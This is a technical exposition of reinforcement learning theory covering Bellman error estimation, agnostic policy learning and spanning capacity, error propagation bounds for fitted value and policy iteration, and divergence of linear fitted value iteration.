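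Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example of the effect. Each episode has two steps, with one available action and no discounting. It starts in A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. The second step gives a reward of 1 from B and 0 from C, so the true values of A, B and C are 1/2, 1 and 0. With these values, the label at A is always off by 1/2 and the labels at B and C are exact, so the squared error per episode is 1/4. The incorrect values 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4 have a squared error of only 1/8, because the label is off by 1/4 at each step. A learner that minimizes this error would therefore learn the wrong values, even with infinite data and a table that can represent the true values exactly.

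The obvious remedy, which Baird proposed in 1995, is to draw two independent next states from the same state-action pair, which gives two labels y₁ and y₂. The average of (f(s,a) − y₁)(f(s,a) − y₂) equals the squared residual, because independent errors average out in the product. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a guarantee for a version of the method that needs no assumption about the data distribution or the MDP. The method needs a simulator, or a system that can return to the previous state and try again. A patient cannot take the same treatment twice from the same starting condition, and in a large state space a recorded dataset rarely contains any state twice.

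Without a second sample, the learner can train a second function h to predict the residual, which is the average of y − f(s,a) at each state-action pair. For a fixed f, the largest possible average of 2h·(y − f) − h² equals the average squared residual, provided that h can be any function. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, White and White, 2021) studies the case where h comes from a restricted class, so the learner measures only the part of the residual that this class can represent. With a rich class, the measured error is close to the full Bellman error, and with a linear class it can be the projected Bellman error, an older objective that underlies several standard algorithms. However, Jiang and Xie point out that the class for h must be able to represent the residuals of all f in F, which is essentially the completeness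 requirement for helper classes.

### Two processes with the same data

Sometimes no estimator can recover the average Bellman error, because the data do not determine it. Patterson and colleagues credit this observation to Sutton and Barto, whose example uses two processes with no choice of action, so T only averages over next states. Rewards in the example range from −1 to 1.

The two-state process moves from A to B with reward 0. From B, it stays in B with reward −1 or returns to A with reward 1, with equal probability. The three-state process replaces B with two states, B₁ and B₂. It moves from A to either of them with equal probability and reward 0. B₁ always returns to A with reward 1, while B₂ gives reward −1 and moves to B₁ or B₂ with equal probability. B₁ and B₂ have the same features, so the learner observes both as "B" and must give them the same value.

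The learner sees the same data from both processes: one A followed by a reward of 0, then a run of Bs, each followed by −1 except the last, which is followed by 1. A run has length k with probability 2^−k. The estimate that is zero everywhere is the true value function of the two-state process, since the reward at B averages zero, so its Bellman error is zero. In the three-state process, the same estimate has a residual of 0 at A, −1 at B₁ and 1 at B₂. The process spends a third of its time in each state, so the Bellman error, which is the mean squared residual, is 2/3.

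The function in F with the smallest Bellman error also differs between the two processes. With γ = 0.9, the smallest mean squared residual in the three-state process is about 0.52, reached by estimating −0.33 at A and 0.17 at B. In the other process, the minimizer is zero. Both processes produce the same data, so a learner cannot determine which function to return, however much data it has.

Patterson and colleagues therefore propose averaging the residual over all hidden states that look alike before squaring it. The −1 at B₁ and the 1 at B₂ then cancel, and the zero function is best in both processes. But this changes the objective, and a learner that uses the new one no longer detects errors that its inputs can't distinguish.

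Distance to the value of a fixed policy is easier to minimize than distance to Q*. If the agent follows the policy and records the return G from each state it visits, the mean squared difference between G and f is the mean squared distance from f to the policy's true value plus the variance of G around that value. That variance is the same for every f, so the learner can identify the closest function but not how close that function is. This method does not extend to Q*, because the learner would need the optimal policy to record its returns.

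The two-process example requires a class that does not contain Q*. In the three-state process the true values of B₁ and B₂ differ, so no function of the learner's features can match both. Chen and Jiang show that this kind of argument cannot prove that a realizable class is unlearnable. Suppose Q* depends only on what the learner observes. Averaging the Bellman equation over the hidden states behind each observation then gives an equation whose coefficients are all determined by the data, provided every observation and action appears. This equation has a unique solution, so two processes with the same data must have the same Q*. Realizability therefore makes Q* identifiable from infinite data, but this does not establish how much data the learner needs when there are too many observations to visit them all.

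### Competing with the best policy in a class

Many of these difficulties come from judging a value function when what we want is a policy. Agnostic policy learning, the setting of Jia and colleagues, drops value functions from the goal altogether. Let J(π) be the expected return of π from the start of an episode. The learner receives a class Π and must return a policy π̂ such that, with high probability,

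J(π̂) ≥ max over π in Π of J(π) − ε.

Averaging the returns from running a policy π gives an estimate of J(π) without a completeness condition or a second sample. The greedy policies of the functions in a value class F form a policy class. This policy class contains an optimal policy if F contains Q*, but it can also contain one when F does not, as the estimate (10, 0) shows. Jia and colleagues argue for this goal on the grounds that realizability rarely holds in practice, and that an optimal policy can be simple even when the optimal value function is very complicated.

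The drawback is that a policy class carries much less information than a value class. In the tree where only one leaf gives a reward of 1, any policy that misses that leaf gets zero. With two actions and 31 levels, the tree has 2³⁰ leaves, about a billion, so a learner that tries a million of them has about a 0.1% chance of finding the reward.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that a very simple class of policies can contain an optimal policy for this problem. Every state has the same single feature, +1 for going left and −1 for going right, and a policy has one weight per level. The policy goes left at a level if its weight there is positive and right if it is negative. Some choice of weights leads to the leaf that has the reward, wherever that leaf is. Any action is optimal off the path to that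 leaf, because both actions have value zero there. The class therefore always contains an optimal policy, but it doesn't help find the leaf with the reward because it has one policy for every leaf.

Neither ties between actions nor the crude feature explains the difficulty. Du and colleagues change the rewards at the leaves so that every state has a unique best action, better than the alternative by at least 1/(2 min{H, d}), where d is the number of features. They also require a margin, meaning that the linear score of the best action exceeds the other action's score by a fixed amount. In supervised learning, a margin can greatly reduce the number of examples a linear classifier needs. Here the learner still needs on the order of min{2^H, 2^d} episodes to get within 1/4 of the optimal return with probability 0.9.

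The construction starts from a tree in which going left is best everywhere and raises the reward of one leaf to 1. This changes the best action in at most one state per level. The feature vectors are points on a sphere in a space whose dimension is proportional to H. Such a sphere can hold exponentially many points, spread out so that a plane can separate any one of them from the rest. A linear rule can therefore choose, with a margin, to go left in every state except whichever one needs a different action.

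The lower bound holds even if the agent knows all the transitions, so exploration in the usual sense isn't the obstacle. Fitting the policy isn't either. With H = 1 the task is to learn a linear classifier, which takes few examples, and the same is true for longer horizons if the learner can watch an expert who follows the optimal policy. What the learner lacks is the labels. Du and colleagues contrast this with a 2013 result by Wen and Van Roy, in which the agent learns quickly if transitions and rewards are deterministic and Q* is exactly linear in the features. An exactly linear Q* lets the values at a few states determine the values elsewhere, while a reward of zero at one leaf of the tree rules out only the policies that lead there. (Even a small approximation error can destroy this advantage of value functions.)

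### Spanning capacity

In the worst case over all classes, the number of samples for agnostic policy learning grows as the smallest of |A|^H, |Π| and |S||A|, divided by ε². Importance sampling on random actions, running every policy in turn, and learning a table come close to matching these three terms, respectively. But some classes are much easier. Jia and colleagues give the example of "singleton" policies, each of which takes action 1 in one special state and action 0 everywhere else. With 20 steps and a million states per step, there are 20 million such policies, and the smallest of the three terms is 2²⁰, about a million. Yet a learner needs only a number of episodes that grows as H³/ε², because the policies behave almost identically.

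In an MDP with deterministic transitions and rewards, we can count the state-action pairs that at least one policy in the class Π reaches at a given step. The spanning capacity of Π, written 𝔠(Π), is the largest such count over all steps and all deterministic MDPs with the given states and actions. It depends only on Π, not on the MDP the agent faces.

For singletons it is H + 1, because every policy follows the always-0 path until it reaches its special state, and there are at most H places to leave that path. If H = 1, it is at most |A|, and for any class it is at most |Π|. For the one-feature policies in the binary tree, it grows as 2^H, since those policies together can reach every leaf.

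With a generative model, this number essentially determines how many samples learning requires. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, a learner needs at least on the order of 𝔠(Π)/ε² samples, and H·𝔠(Π)·log|Π|/ε² are enough, up to constants and the dependence on the failure probability. The lower bound comes from hiding a reward at one of the 𝔠(Π) pairs that the policies can reach, as in the tree. For the upper bound, the learner queries the simulator once for each state-action pair that some policy in Π would reach, and keeps the sampled next states. These samples define a deterministic MDP with at most H·𝔠(Π) pairs, in which the return of every policy in Π equals its true value on average. Averaging over about log|Π|/ε² such MDPs gives accurate estimates for all of Π at once, just as one held-out dataset can be used to evaluate many classifiers.

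Learning is harder with online access. Jia and colleagues construct, for each ℓ from 2 to H and suitably small ε, a class with spanning capacity at most on the order of H^(4ℓ+2) for which any online learner needs about 1/ε^ℓ episodes, or 2^(H/3) if that is smaller. With ℓ = √H and ε = 2^(−√H), the capacity grows roughly as 2^(√H log H), while the number of episodes needed grows exponentially in H.

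The hard instances consist of combination locks, chains of states in which the agent must take the correct action H times in a row to get a better chance of reward. Each episode starts in one of 2^(2H) locks at random, so an online learner practically never sees the same lock twice and can't work out its combination by trial and error. A simulator removes this difficulty by letting the learner return to the same lock. Deterministic transitions also remove it, because the agent can then repeat its own path, and the capacity again determines the sample complexity up to a factor of H log|Π|.

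Online learning becomes feasible if Π also has the sunflower property defined by Jia and colleagues. This property requires a small core of policies such that every policy in Π acts like some core policy except on trajectories that pass through a few special states. The learner runs the core policies, reuses their data for all of Π, and separately handles the special states it reaches often. Singletons have this property. Neither the sunflower property nor small capacity is enough alone, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) still lists the exact sample complexity of the online setting as an open problem.

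### What stronger access to the environment buys

Spanning capacity is a worst case over MDPs, and it is exponentially large for many natural classes, including linear policies. The coverability of an MDP is the smallest coverage coefficient C that a single data distribution can achieve for all policies in Π. Jia and colleagues prove that the spanning capacity of Π equals its largest coverability over all MDPs. The question is whether the number of samples can depend on the coverability of the particular MDP instead of this worst case.

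In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) construct problems with two actions and coverability 2 in which a learner with a generative model still needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon H. The bound applies to deterministic algorithms that return a member of the policy class Π. It holds even though Π satisfies policy completeness, meaning that for every π in Π, the policy that is greedy for Q^π is also in Π.

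These problems are combination locks in which the agent sees observations instead of the states themselves. A state on the correct path has 2^H possible observations and a state off it has 2^(2H), so a learner that queries the simulator at arbitrary observations almost always lands off the path. A good data distribution exists, but the learner can't find it. By contrast, if the learner has a class of value functions that contains Q*, a 2024 result gives an algorithm that uses a number of samples polynomial in the coverability and in log|F|. It needs only a local simulator, which can return to states the agent has already visited but not to others. A local simulator also makes double sampling possible, because the agent can go back and draw a second next state.

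Alternatively, the learner can be given reset access, which lets it start episodes from a distribution μ that covers all policies in Π well, in addition to the normal start. If Π is policy complete, a classical algorithm called Policy Search by Dynamic Programming then learns efficiently by choosing the actions for the last step first and working backwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that resets are not enough without assumptions on Π, using an example where the coverage coefficient is 6 and the learner still needs exponentially many samples.

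The construction adds decoy states that the agent can reach only through resets. A reset puts the agent in a good state with probability 1/4, in a decoy with probability 1/4, and in a state off the path with probability 1/2, where the final reward is a fair coin flip. The decoys give a reward of 0 where the good states give 1, and 1 where the good states give 0. Any sequence of actions after a reset is therefore rewarded half the time, so the learner learns nothing about which sequence is correct. This construction works only if the class does not contain the optimal policy. For classes that do contain it, the paper shows that Policy Search by Dynamic Programming and a related algorithm can fail, but leaves open whether every algorithm must.

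Combining resets with a local simulator works in at least one family of problems, Block MDPs, where a small number of hidden states generate all the observations and no two hidden states share an observation. The learner doesn't know which observations come from the same hidden state, but with a local simulator it can return to one observation many times, try different policies from it, and use the rewards to find out which observations behave alike. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step to build a small tabular MDP, a "policy emulator", in which every policy in Π has nearly its true value, and then picks the best policy there. The number of samples needed is polynomial in the number of hidden states, the number of actions, H, 1/ε, log|Π| and a coverage coefficient stricter than C. Π need not contain a good policy, and the learner needs no class of value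 functions.

| Access | Cost guaranteed for every MDP | Cost if some distribution covers all of Π well |
|---|---|---|
| Online | can be far above the spanning capacity; polynomial in it if Π also has the sunflower property | can be exponential |
| Local simulator or generative model | proportional to the spanning capacity, up to H log∣Π∣ | can be exponential, even if Π is policy complete |
| Resets to a covering distribution | no better than online if the resets are uninformative | polynomial if Π is policy complete, can be exponential otherwise |
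| Resets and a local simulator | at most that of the local simulator | polynomial in Block MDPs, under the stricter coverage condition |

An expert can replace some of this access. Li considers a learner that can ask for the expert's value of any action in a given state. If the expert's policy is in Π, the sample complexity depends on log|Π|, |A| and H, but not on the spanning capacity. Otherwise, it can again grow at least in proportion to the spanning capacity, even though the expert's answers are just as accurate.

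## How approximation errors accumulate through repeated Bellman backups

Value iteration converges to Q* from any starting function if every backup is exact. A learner with a restricted class F usually cannot make exact backups, because the Bellman backup Tf of a function f in F tends to lie outside F. Instead, it fits a member of F to the backup, then backs up the fitted function in the next round. This procedure is fitted value iteration, or fitted Q-iteration when the functions are Q-functions. Each fit leaves an error that carries into later backups. Let ε be the largest of these errors, so that ‖f_{k+1} − Tf_k‖ ≤ ε after every round k.

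### The classical bound

The triangle inequality and the shrinking property of T give

‖f_{k+1} − Q*‖ ≤ ‖f_{k+1} − Tf_k‖ + ‖Tf_k − TQ*‖ ≤ ε + γ‖f_k − Q*‖.

Each round multiplies the old error by at most γ and adds at most ε. After k rounds the distance to Q* is at most γ^k ‖f₀ − Q*‖ + ε(1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1)), which tends to ε/(1−γ). The error converges to this limit if every fit is too high by ε everywhere. Such an error doesn't change the greedy policy, because it adds the same constant to the value of every action.

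Other errors do change the policy. Acting greedily on an estimate within δ of Q* costs at most 2δ/(1−γ), as the previous section showed. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994), proved this bound, a slight improvement on one that Bertsekas gave in 1987. With δ = ε/(1−γ), the agent's eventual loss is at most

2ε/(1−γ)².

Many papers state the bound as 2γε/(1−γ)². That version applies to estimates of state values, where the agent looks one step ahead and this lookahead multiplies the error by another factor of γ.

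Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every fit is accurate to within ε = 0.01. At γ = 0.9, where no return exceeds 10, the loss is at most 2. At γ = 0.99, where no return exceeds 100, the bound is 200, which is larger than any possible loss. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 at γ = 0.99, every fit would have to be accurate to within 0.00005.

A policy can also have a small loss and still fail at its task. Singh and Yee point out that if the only goal is to reach some state, a low discount factor can make a policy that never reaches it look almost as good as the optimal one. If the goal is 50 steps away and γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for reaching it has a discounted value of only about 0.005.

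The same argument works for episodes of H steps without discounting. With j steps remaining, the estimate has gone through j fits and is off by at most jε, so the greedy action costs at most 2jε. Adding this up from j = 1 to H gives a total of H(H+1)ε, which grows like H²ε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01 it is 101 on a scale of 100. (This version turns out to be far too pessimistic, for a reason that the telescoping identity below makes clear.)

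### Which error enters the bound

Here ε is the distance between a backup and the function the learner fits to it. If the learner always picks the closest member of F, ε is at most the inherent Bellman error ε_BE. The misspecification level ε_Q does not bound ε.

A class with two members shows the difference between ε_Q and ε_BE. Suppose there is one state and one action, with reward 0.1 and γ = 0.9, so that Q* = 1, and let F = {0, 1}. The class contains Q*, so ε_Q = 0. But the backup of 0 is 0.1, and the closest member of F to 0.1 is 0, so a learner that starts at 0 stays there. Each round has a fitting error of ε_BE = 0.1, and the learner's distance from Q* is 1, which equals the limit 0.1/(1−0.9). With a linear class, the successive fits may grow without limit even though F contains Q*.

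In practice ε can also exceed ε_BE, because a fit that minimizes average squared error can be badly wrong at a few states.

### An example that attains the bound

In *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, Scherrer and Lesner (2012) showed that the factor 1/(1−γ)² is not conservative for the unmodified algorithm, although they report that many people thought it was. They did so by adapting an example that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had used for policy iteration.

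The states form a chain 1, 2, 3, and so on. In state 1 the agent stays put and receives nothing. In any other state i it can move to i − 1 for a reward of 0, or stay for a penalty. Always moving is optimal, so the optimal value is 0 everywhere. The penalty for staying is 2ε(γ − γ^i)/(1−γ), which for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 approaches 0.18 far along the chain. (The rewards are negative, but adding 0.18 to all of them changes no comparison.)

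The learner estimates state values and starts with the exact answer, zero. In round k its fit is 0.01 too low at state k, 0.01 too high at state k + 1, and exact elsewhere. Each backup moves the earlier errors one state further along the chain and multiplies them by 0.9, and the new errors add to them. After many rounds the estimate is about −0.1 at state k and +0.1 at state k + 1, the largest errors possible under the limit ε/(1−γ).

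In state k + 1, moving to state k appears to be worth 0.9 · (−0.1) = −0.09, and staying appears to be worth −0.18 + 0.9 · 0.1 = −0.09. The two are tied, so the greedy policy may stay. If it does, it stays in every later step and loses 0.18 each time, for a discounted total of 1.8. This equals the bound for state values, 2 · 0.9 · 0.01/0.01 = 1.8.

The errors in this example have the worst possible signs and move along the chain in step with the backups. Independent errors of random sign would mostly cancel: along a fixed path at γ = 0.9, their discounted sum would typically be about 2.3ε instead of 10ε. This is some reason to expect better results when the errors come from noise in the data. There is much less reason to expect them when the errors come from the function class, since a class that cannot represent some feature of the backups will tend to err in the same direction every time.

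### Changing the policy at every step

Most of the 1.8 loss comes from repeating one mistake. The policy from round k mistakenly stays in state k + 1 and moves in every other state, while the policy from round k − 1 makes the same mistake in state k. An agent that used the newest policy for its first action and the previous round's policy for the next would stay once, lose 0.18, and then move down the chain without further loss.

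Scherrer and Lesner prove that this works in general. Their agent cycles through the last m greedy policies, newest first. As the number of rounds grows, its loss is at most

2γε / ((1−γ)(1−γ^m)).

Setting m = 1 gives the classical bound. As m grows, the bound falls toward 2γε/(1−γ), which removes one factor of 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 198 with one policy, about 21 with ten, about 3.1 with a hundred, and about 2 if the agent cycles through all the policies.

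In value iteration, f_k approximates the value of taking an action, then following the greedy policy for f_{k−1}, then the greedy policy for f_{k−2}, and so on. An agent that follows this whole sequence carries out the plan that the backups evaluated, while an agent that repeats the greedy policy for f_k does not. This is why a near-optimal policy is easier to find if the rule may change between steps. Scherrer and Lesner remark that this is a little odd, because some optimal policy always uses the same rule at every step.

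Lesner and Scherrer (2013), in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, extended the guarantee to a family of methods that includes both value and policy iteration, and they constructed a deterministic MDP for which the guarantee is tight. A cycle of length 1/(1−γ) gets within a factor of 1.6 of the best possible bound, but at γ = 0.99 it requires storing 100 value functions, each of which may be a large neural network. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, suspect that this memory requirement is why practitioners have not adopted non-stationary policies.

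### The telescoping identity

A different analysis removes the same factor without changing the policy. It uses the Bellman residuals to bound the loss in return directly, without first bounding the distance to Q*.

Take any policy π and any function f. If the agent follows π from the start, f predicts that the return will be f(s₀,a₀) on average. At step t, compare the prediction f(s_t,a_t) with the reward plus the discounted next prediction, r_t + γf(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}). Multiply the difference by γ^t and add up over all steps. Every prediction after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves f(s₀,a₀) minus the return. The average difference at a state-action pair is f − T^π f, where T^π is the backup for policy π. So if E^π[g] is the average of g(s,a) over the visits d^π of policy π, then

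(average of f(s₀,a₀)) − J(π) = E^π[f − T^π f] / (1−γ).

The error in the predicted return exactly equals the average Bellman residual along the policy's own path, times the effective horizon.

To compare the greedy policy π_f with an optimal policy π*, apply the identity to both. The difference J(π*) − J(π_f) splits into three parts: how much f underestimates the return of π*, how much higher f rates the first action of π* than that of π_f, and how much f overestimates the return of π_f. The middle part is never positive, because π_f takes the action that f rates highest. For the first part, T^π* f is never larger than Tf, since T takes the maximum over actions. For the last part the two backups are equal. Therefore

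J(π*) − J(π_f) ≤ ( E^π*[Tf − f] + E^π_f[f − Tf] ) / (1−γ).

If the Bellman residual of f is at most ρ in absolute value everywhere, the loss of the greedy policy is at most 2ρ/(1−γ). Xie and Jiang credit this worst-case bound to Williams and Baird (1993). The older argument first bounds the distance from f to Q* by ρ/(1−γ), then bounds the loss in terms of that distance, which gives 2ρ/(1−γ)². Each step is tight, but for different functions. The distance reaches ρ/(1−γ) when f differs from Q* by a constant, which does not change the greedy policy.

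In the earlier example with one state, two actions and γ = 0.9, the estimate (1.5, 1.4) is 0.5 away from Q* = (1, 0.9), so the distance bound on the loss is 10, the largest possible return. The estimate's residual is only 0.05, so the residual bound is 1. The true loss is zero. For the estimate (0.94, 0.96), which ranks the actions wrongly, the residual f − Tf is −0.024 for a₁ and 0.096 for a₂. The optimal policy always takes a₁ and the greedy policy always takes a₂, so the averaged bound is (0.024 + 0.096)/0.1 = 1.2, while the true loss is 1.

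The averages also use signed residuals, so a residual of +0.1 at one visited state can cancel a residual of −0.1 at another. Squaring the residuals prevents this cancellation.

For episodes of H steps, where each step h has its own function f_h, Jiang and Xie give a version of the identity that compares f_h with the backup of f_{h+1}. Each fit keeps this difference to at most ε, so the loss is at most 2Hε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 2, while the earlier argument gave 101. The factor H² in the earlier argument came from bounding the distance to Q* at every step and then summing those bounds over the episode. The time-dependent greedy policy already changes at every step, as the cycling policies do.

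### Why value iteration does not control its own residual

The residual bound cannot be applied to discounted value iteration with ρ = ε, because each fit makes f_k close to Tf_{k−1}, while the residual compares f_k with Tf_k. Tf_{k−1} and Tf_k can differ by up to γ‖f_k − f_{k−1}‖, and successive functions can remain up to 2ε/(1−γ) apart however many iterations are run. The residual can therefore be as large as (1+γ)ε/(1−γ), so the bound regains the missing factor of 1/(1−γ).

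In the chain, the estimate at state k + 1 is +0.1 after round k and −0.1 after the next round. The residual there is 0.19, even though each fit is off by at most 0.01.

If the iteration settles on one function, f_k and f_{k−1} agree, the residual is at most ε, and the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ). Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, notes that this bound is tighter than the classical one for state values whenever γ > 1/2. However, the iteration may not converge. Chen and Jiang relate convergence to the method that minimizes the residual over F, using a second class to estimate the backups. When F itself serves as the second class and the smallest estimated residual is zero, the minimizer is a fixed point of fitted Q-iteration. If the smallest estimated residual is positive, fitted Q-iteration has no fixed point and keeps oscillating.

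If a learner could minimize the worst-case Bellman residual over F, its greedy policy would lose at most 2(1+γ)ε_Q/(1−γ), because the smallest residual in F is at most (1+γ)ε_Q. This bound is less than twice the bound for acting greedily on the member of F closest to Q*. With ε_Q = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most about 4 out of a maximum return of 100. Value iteration has no comparable guarantee, as the class {0, 1} showed. The obstacle to minimizing the residual is the double-sampling problem.

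### From worst-case errors to averages

Regression controls average errors under the data distribution ν, and the telescoping bound involves only averages, under the visits of two policies. If the coverage coefficient of both policies is at most C, the loss is at most

2√C/(1−γ) · (root-mean-square residual on the data).

C is a crude summary because it depends only on the largest ratio. Xie and Jiang replace it with the average of (d^π/ν)² over the data, which is never larger than C. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time on state-action pairs that make up 0.01% of the data, and otherwise matches the data. Then C is 100, but the average squared ratio is only about 2. The factor in the bound is the square root of these values, so it falls from 10 to about 1.4.

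*Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) had made a similar improvement for value and policy iteration. Its example is a policy that drifts to one end of a chain of N states, and it concludes that with uniform data the dependence on N improves from √N to N^(1/4). That cannot be right in general. If the policy ends up in a single state and all the error is in that state, the error there is √N times the root-mean-square error on the data, so no valid bound can grow more slowly than √N. Averaging the squared ratio helps when the policy rarely visits poorly covered states, but this policy spends nearly all its time in one.

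The function class can weaken the coverage requirement further. The argument uses only the ratio of the average squared Bellman residual over the states and actions the policy visits to the average on the data, so, as Jiang and Xie explain, we can measure coverage by the largest such ratio over the functions in F. If F is linear and Bellman complete, the residuals are also linear in the features. The data then need to cover only the directions in feature space that the policy uses, and they can do so even if they miss most states.

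### Coverage for value iteration

Value iteration needs more. Its errors arise in different rounds and reach the final policy through different sequences of actions, so the coverage condition has to hold for each step separately. Munos defines c(m) as the largest ratio between the probability of being in some state after m steps, under any sequence of m policies, and the frequency of that state in the data. These ratios are then averaged into one coefficient,

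C₂ = (1−γ)² · Σ m γ^(m−1) c(m), summed over m ≥ 1.

The weights add up to 1. They include the factor m because an error may pass through some number of backups and then some number of steps of the final policy, and a total delay of m can be split between the two in m ways. The average delay under these weights is (1+γ)/(1−γ), or 199 steps at γ = 0.99, so the data have to match what policies do roughly two effective horizons ahead.

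If every fit has a mean absolute error of at most ε on the data, the eventual loss, averaged over start states, is at most 2γC₂ε/(1−γ)². With root-mean-square errors, √C₂ replaces C₂. The factor 1/(1−γ)² remains, but regression can now make ε small.

Munos illustrates the gain with a row of N states that has a reward of 1 at each end and 0 elsewhere. The agent chooses left or right, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. The function class contains only straight lines, which fit two isolated spikes poorly. The line with the smallest maximum error is the constant 1/2, which is off by 1/2 at every state however long the row is. At γ = 0.9 the classical bound on the loss is then 90, although no value can exceed 10. The line with the smallest mean absolute error is zero, which is wrong only at the two ends, so ε = 2/N. With uniform data, C₂ is at most 18.1 for every N, so a row of a million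 states has an average loss of at most 0.007. The problem is easy because most states are too far from either end for any policy to earn much there, but the worst-case bound does not reflect this.

Step-by-step coverage can also be needlessly strict. Xie and Jiang consider a long chain of states with a single action and data from the only possible policy. The overall visit ratio is 1 everywhere, but the policy is always in state t at step t, and that state makes up only a fraction (1−γ)γ^t of the data. Any coefficient that averages the step-by-step ratios is therefore at least 1/(1−γ), and with Munos's weights it is infinite. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) uses the same kind of chain to separate coefficients based on an optimal policy's overall visits from those that treat each step separately.

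Such coefficients are hard to compute for a real problem. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) argues that they depend on every state that any policy can reach, and that it is hard to infer from them which data to collect.

### Early and late errors

The classical bound replaces every round's error with the largest one, but the recursion behind it accounts for each error separately. An error made j rounds before the end contributes at most γ^j times its size to the error in the final estimate. This factor falls to about a tenth after 22 rounds at γ = 0.9 and after about 230 rounds at γ = 0.99.

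Farahmand and colleagues carry these weights through to the policy's loss and conclude that a learner should put more effort into late rounds, with more samples or a richer class. They tested this with a table of values on a chain of 100 states and two actions, replacing the old samples with new ones every 20 rounds. A schedule with exponentially growing sample sizes ended much closer to Q* than one that drew the same number each time, though both used almost the same total number of samples. The advice applies less to a learner that reuses one fixed dataset in every round, since it has no samples to save for later.

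Their coverage coefficient for value iteration is also less demanding than Munos's. It depends on the visits of one arbitrary policy combined with those of an optimal policy, whereas Munos's allows a different arbitrary policy at every step.

### Value iteration, policy iteration and residual minimization

Policy iteration estimates Q^π for the current policy and then switches to the greedy policy for that estimate. If each estimate is within ε of Q^π, the greedy action loses at most 2ε per step compared with the best action under Q^π, so the new policy can be worse than the old one by at most 2ε/(1−γ). By a similar argument, each round multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most γ and adds a loss of at most 2ε/(1−γ), which gives a bound of 2ε/(1−γ)² in the limit. The chain above attains the corresponding bound for state values. Cycling through the last m policies helps here too, but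 Scherrer and Lesner had to change the algorithm as well as its output, so that each round evaluates the cycling policy instead of the newest one.

Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford proposed in 2002, mixes a small amount of the new policy into the old one in each round. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) argues that the algorithm's coverage constant is better than those of the other schemes because it depends roughly on only the states an optimal policy visits, which a domain expert may know. Xie and Jiang note that concrete versions typically have to run the current policy in the environment, so these versions do not work with a fixed dataset.

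Residual minimization has the smaller factor. For the version with a helper class for the backups, Xie and Jiang bound the loss by 2√(2C)/(1−γ) times the sum of two approximation errors, plus a term for finite data, where C is the averaged squared ratio. The first error is the smallest root-mean-square residual in F, and the second is the largest distance from any backup to the helper class. They measure the loss against the best greedy policy that F offers, but the same proof works for an optimal policy if the data cover it.

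They also propose a version that avoids squares. Given a class W of weight functions w(s,a), the learner picks the f in F that minimizes the largest absolute weighted average of r + γ max_a′ f(s′,a′) − f(s,a) over w in W. One next state per state-action pair is enough, because double sampling is a problem only when the average over next states is inside a square. If W contains the ratios d^π/ν for all greedy policies of F, these weighted averages are exactly the ones in the telescoping bound, so no coverage coefficient multiplies the approximation error. Suppose one function has a small residual everywhere, and another has an equally small residual on the data but a much larger one along its own greedy path. The squared loss is the same for both, but the weighted method chooses the first. However, W, or weighted sums of its members, must be able to represent the ratios, which are also unknown.

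The table gives the factor on ε for estimates of state values.

| Method | What ε measures | Factor on ε | At γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, last greedy policy | error of each fit to a backup | 2γ/(1−γ)² | 19,800 |
| Value iteration, cycling through the last 100 policies | error of each fit to a backup | 2γ/((1−γ)(1−γ^100)) | about 312 |
| Policy iteration, last greedy policy | error in the value of each policy | 2γ/(1−γ)² | 19,800 |
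| Residual minimization | residual of the function returned | 2/(1−γ) | 200 |

The factors are not directly comparable because ε stands for a different quantity in each method. In value iteration, ε is small if F is nearly Bellman complete. In policy iteration, it is small if F nearly contains Q^π for the policies the method evaluates. For residual minimization, F only needs to nearly contain Q*, provided that the learner can measure residuals. With a fixed dataset, measuring them again requires a helper class that nearly contains the backup of every function in F. A class can satisfy one of these conditions and badly violate another, so the method with the larger factor may well have the better guarantee.

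## Why fitted value iteration can diverge although the class contains the answer

The error bounds for fitted value iteration all assume that the error of every fit is at most some number ε. With a linear class, there may be no such ε. The fitting error can grow from round to round and make the estimate diverge to infinity, even if F contains the exact answer and the data cover every state.

Suppose the learner fits each backup Tf by least squares, choosing the member of F with the smallest average squared distance to Tf under the data distribution ν. This fit is a projection of Tf onto F. Jiang and Xie regard this repeated regression as the prototype of many popular methods. The examples below assume unlimited data, so noise plays no part in the failures.

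### Two states and one weight

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, give a two-state example. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. There is only one action and all rewards are zero, so the true value is zero in both states. The class has a single feature, which is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so a weight θ gives estimates of θ and 2θ. Setting θ = 0 gives the true values exactly, so the class is realizable.

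Suppose both states count equally in the fit. Since both lead to state 2, where the current estimate is 2θ_k, the backup is 2γθ_k in both states. The learner then picks the θ that minimizes

(θ − 2γθ_k)² + (2θ − 2γθ_k)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5θ = 6γθ_k, so

θ_{k+1} = (6γ/5) θ_k.

The weight shrinks to the correct value of zero if γ is below 5/6, but any nonzero starting weight grows without limit if γ is above 5/6. At γ = 0.95, each round multiplies the error by 1.14, so 50 rounds multiply it by about 700.

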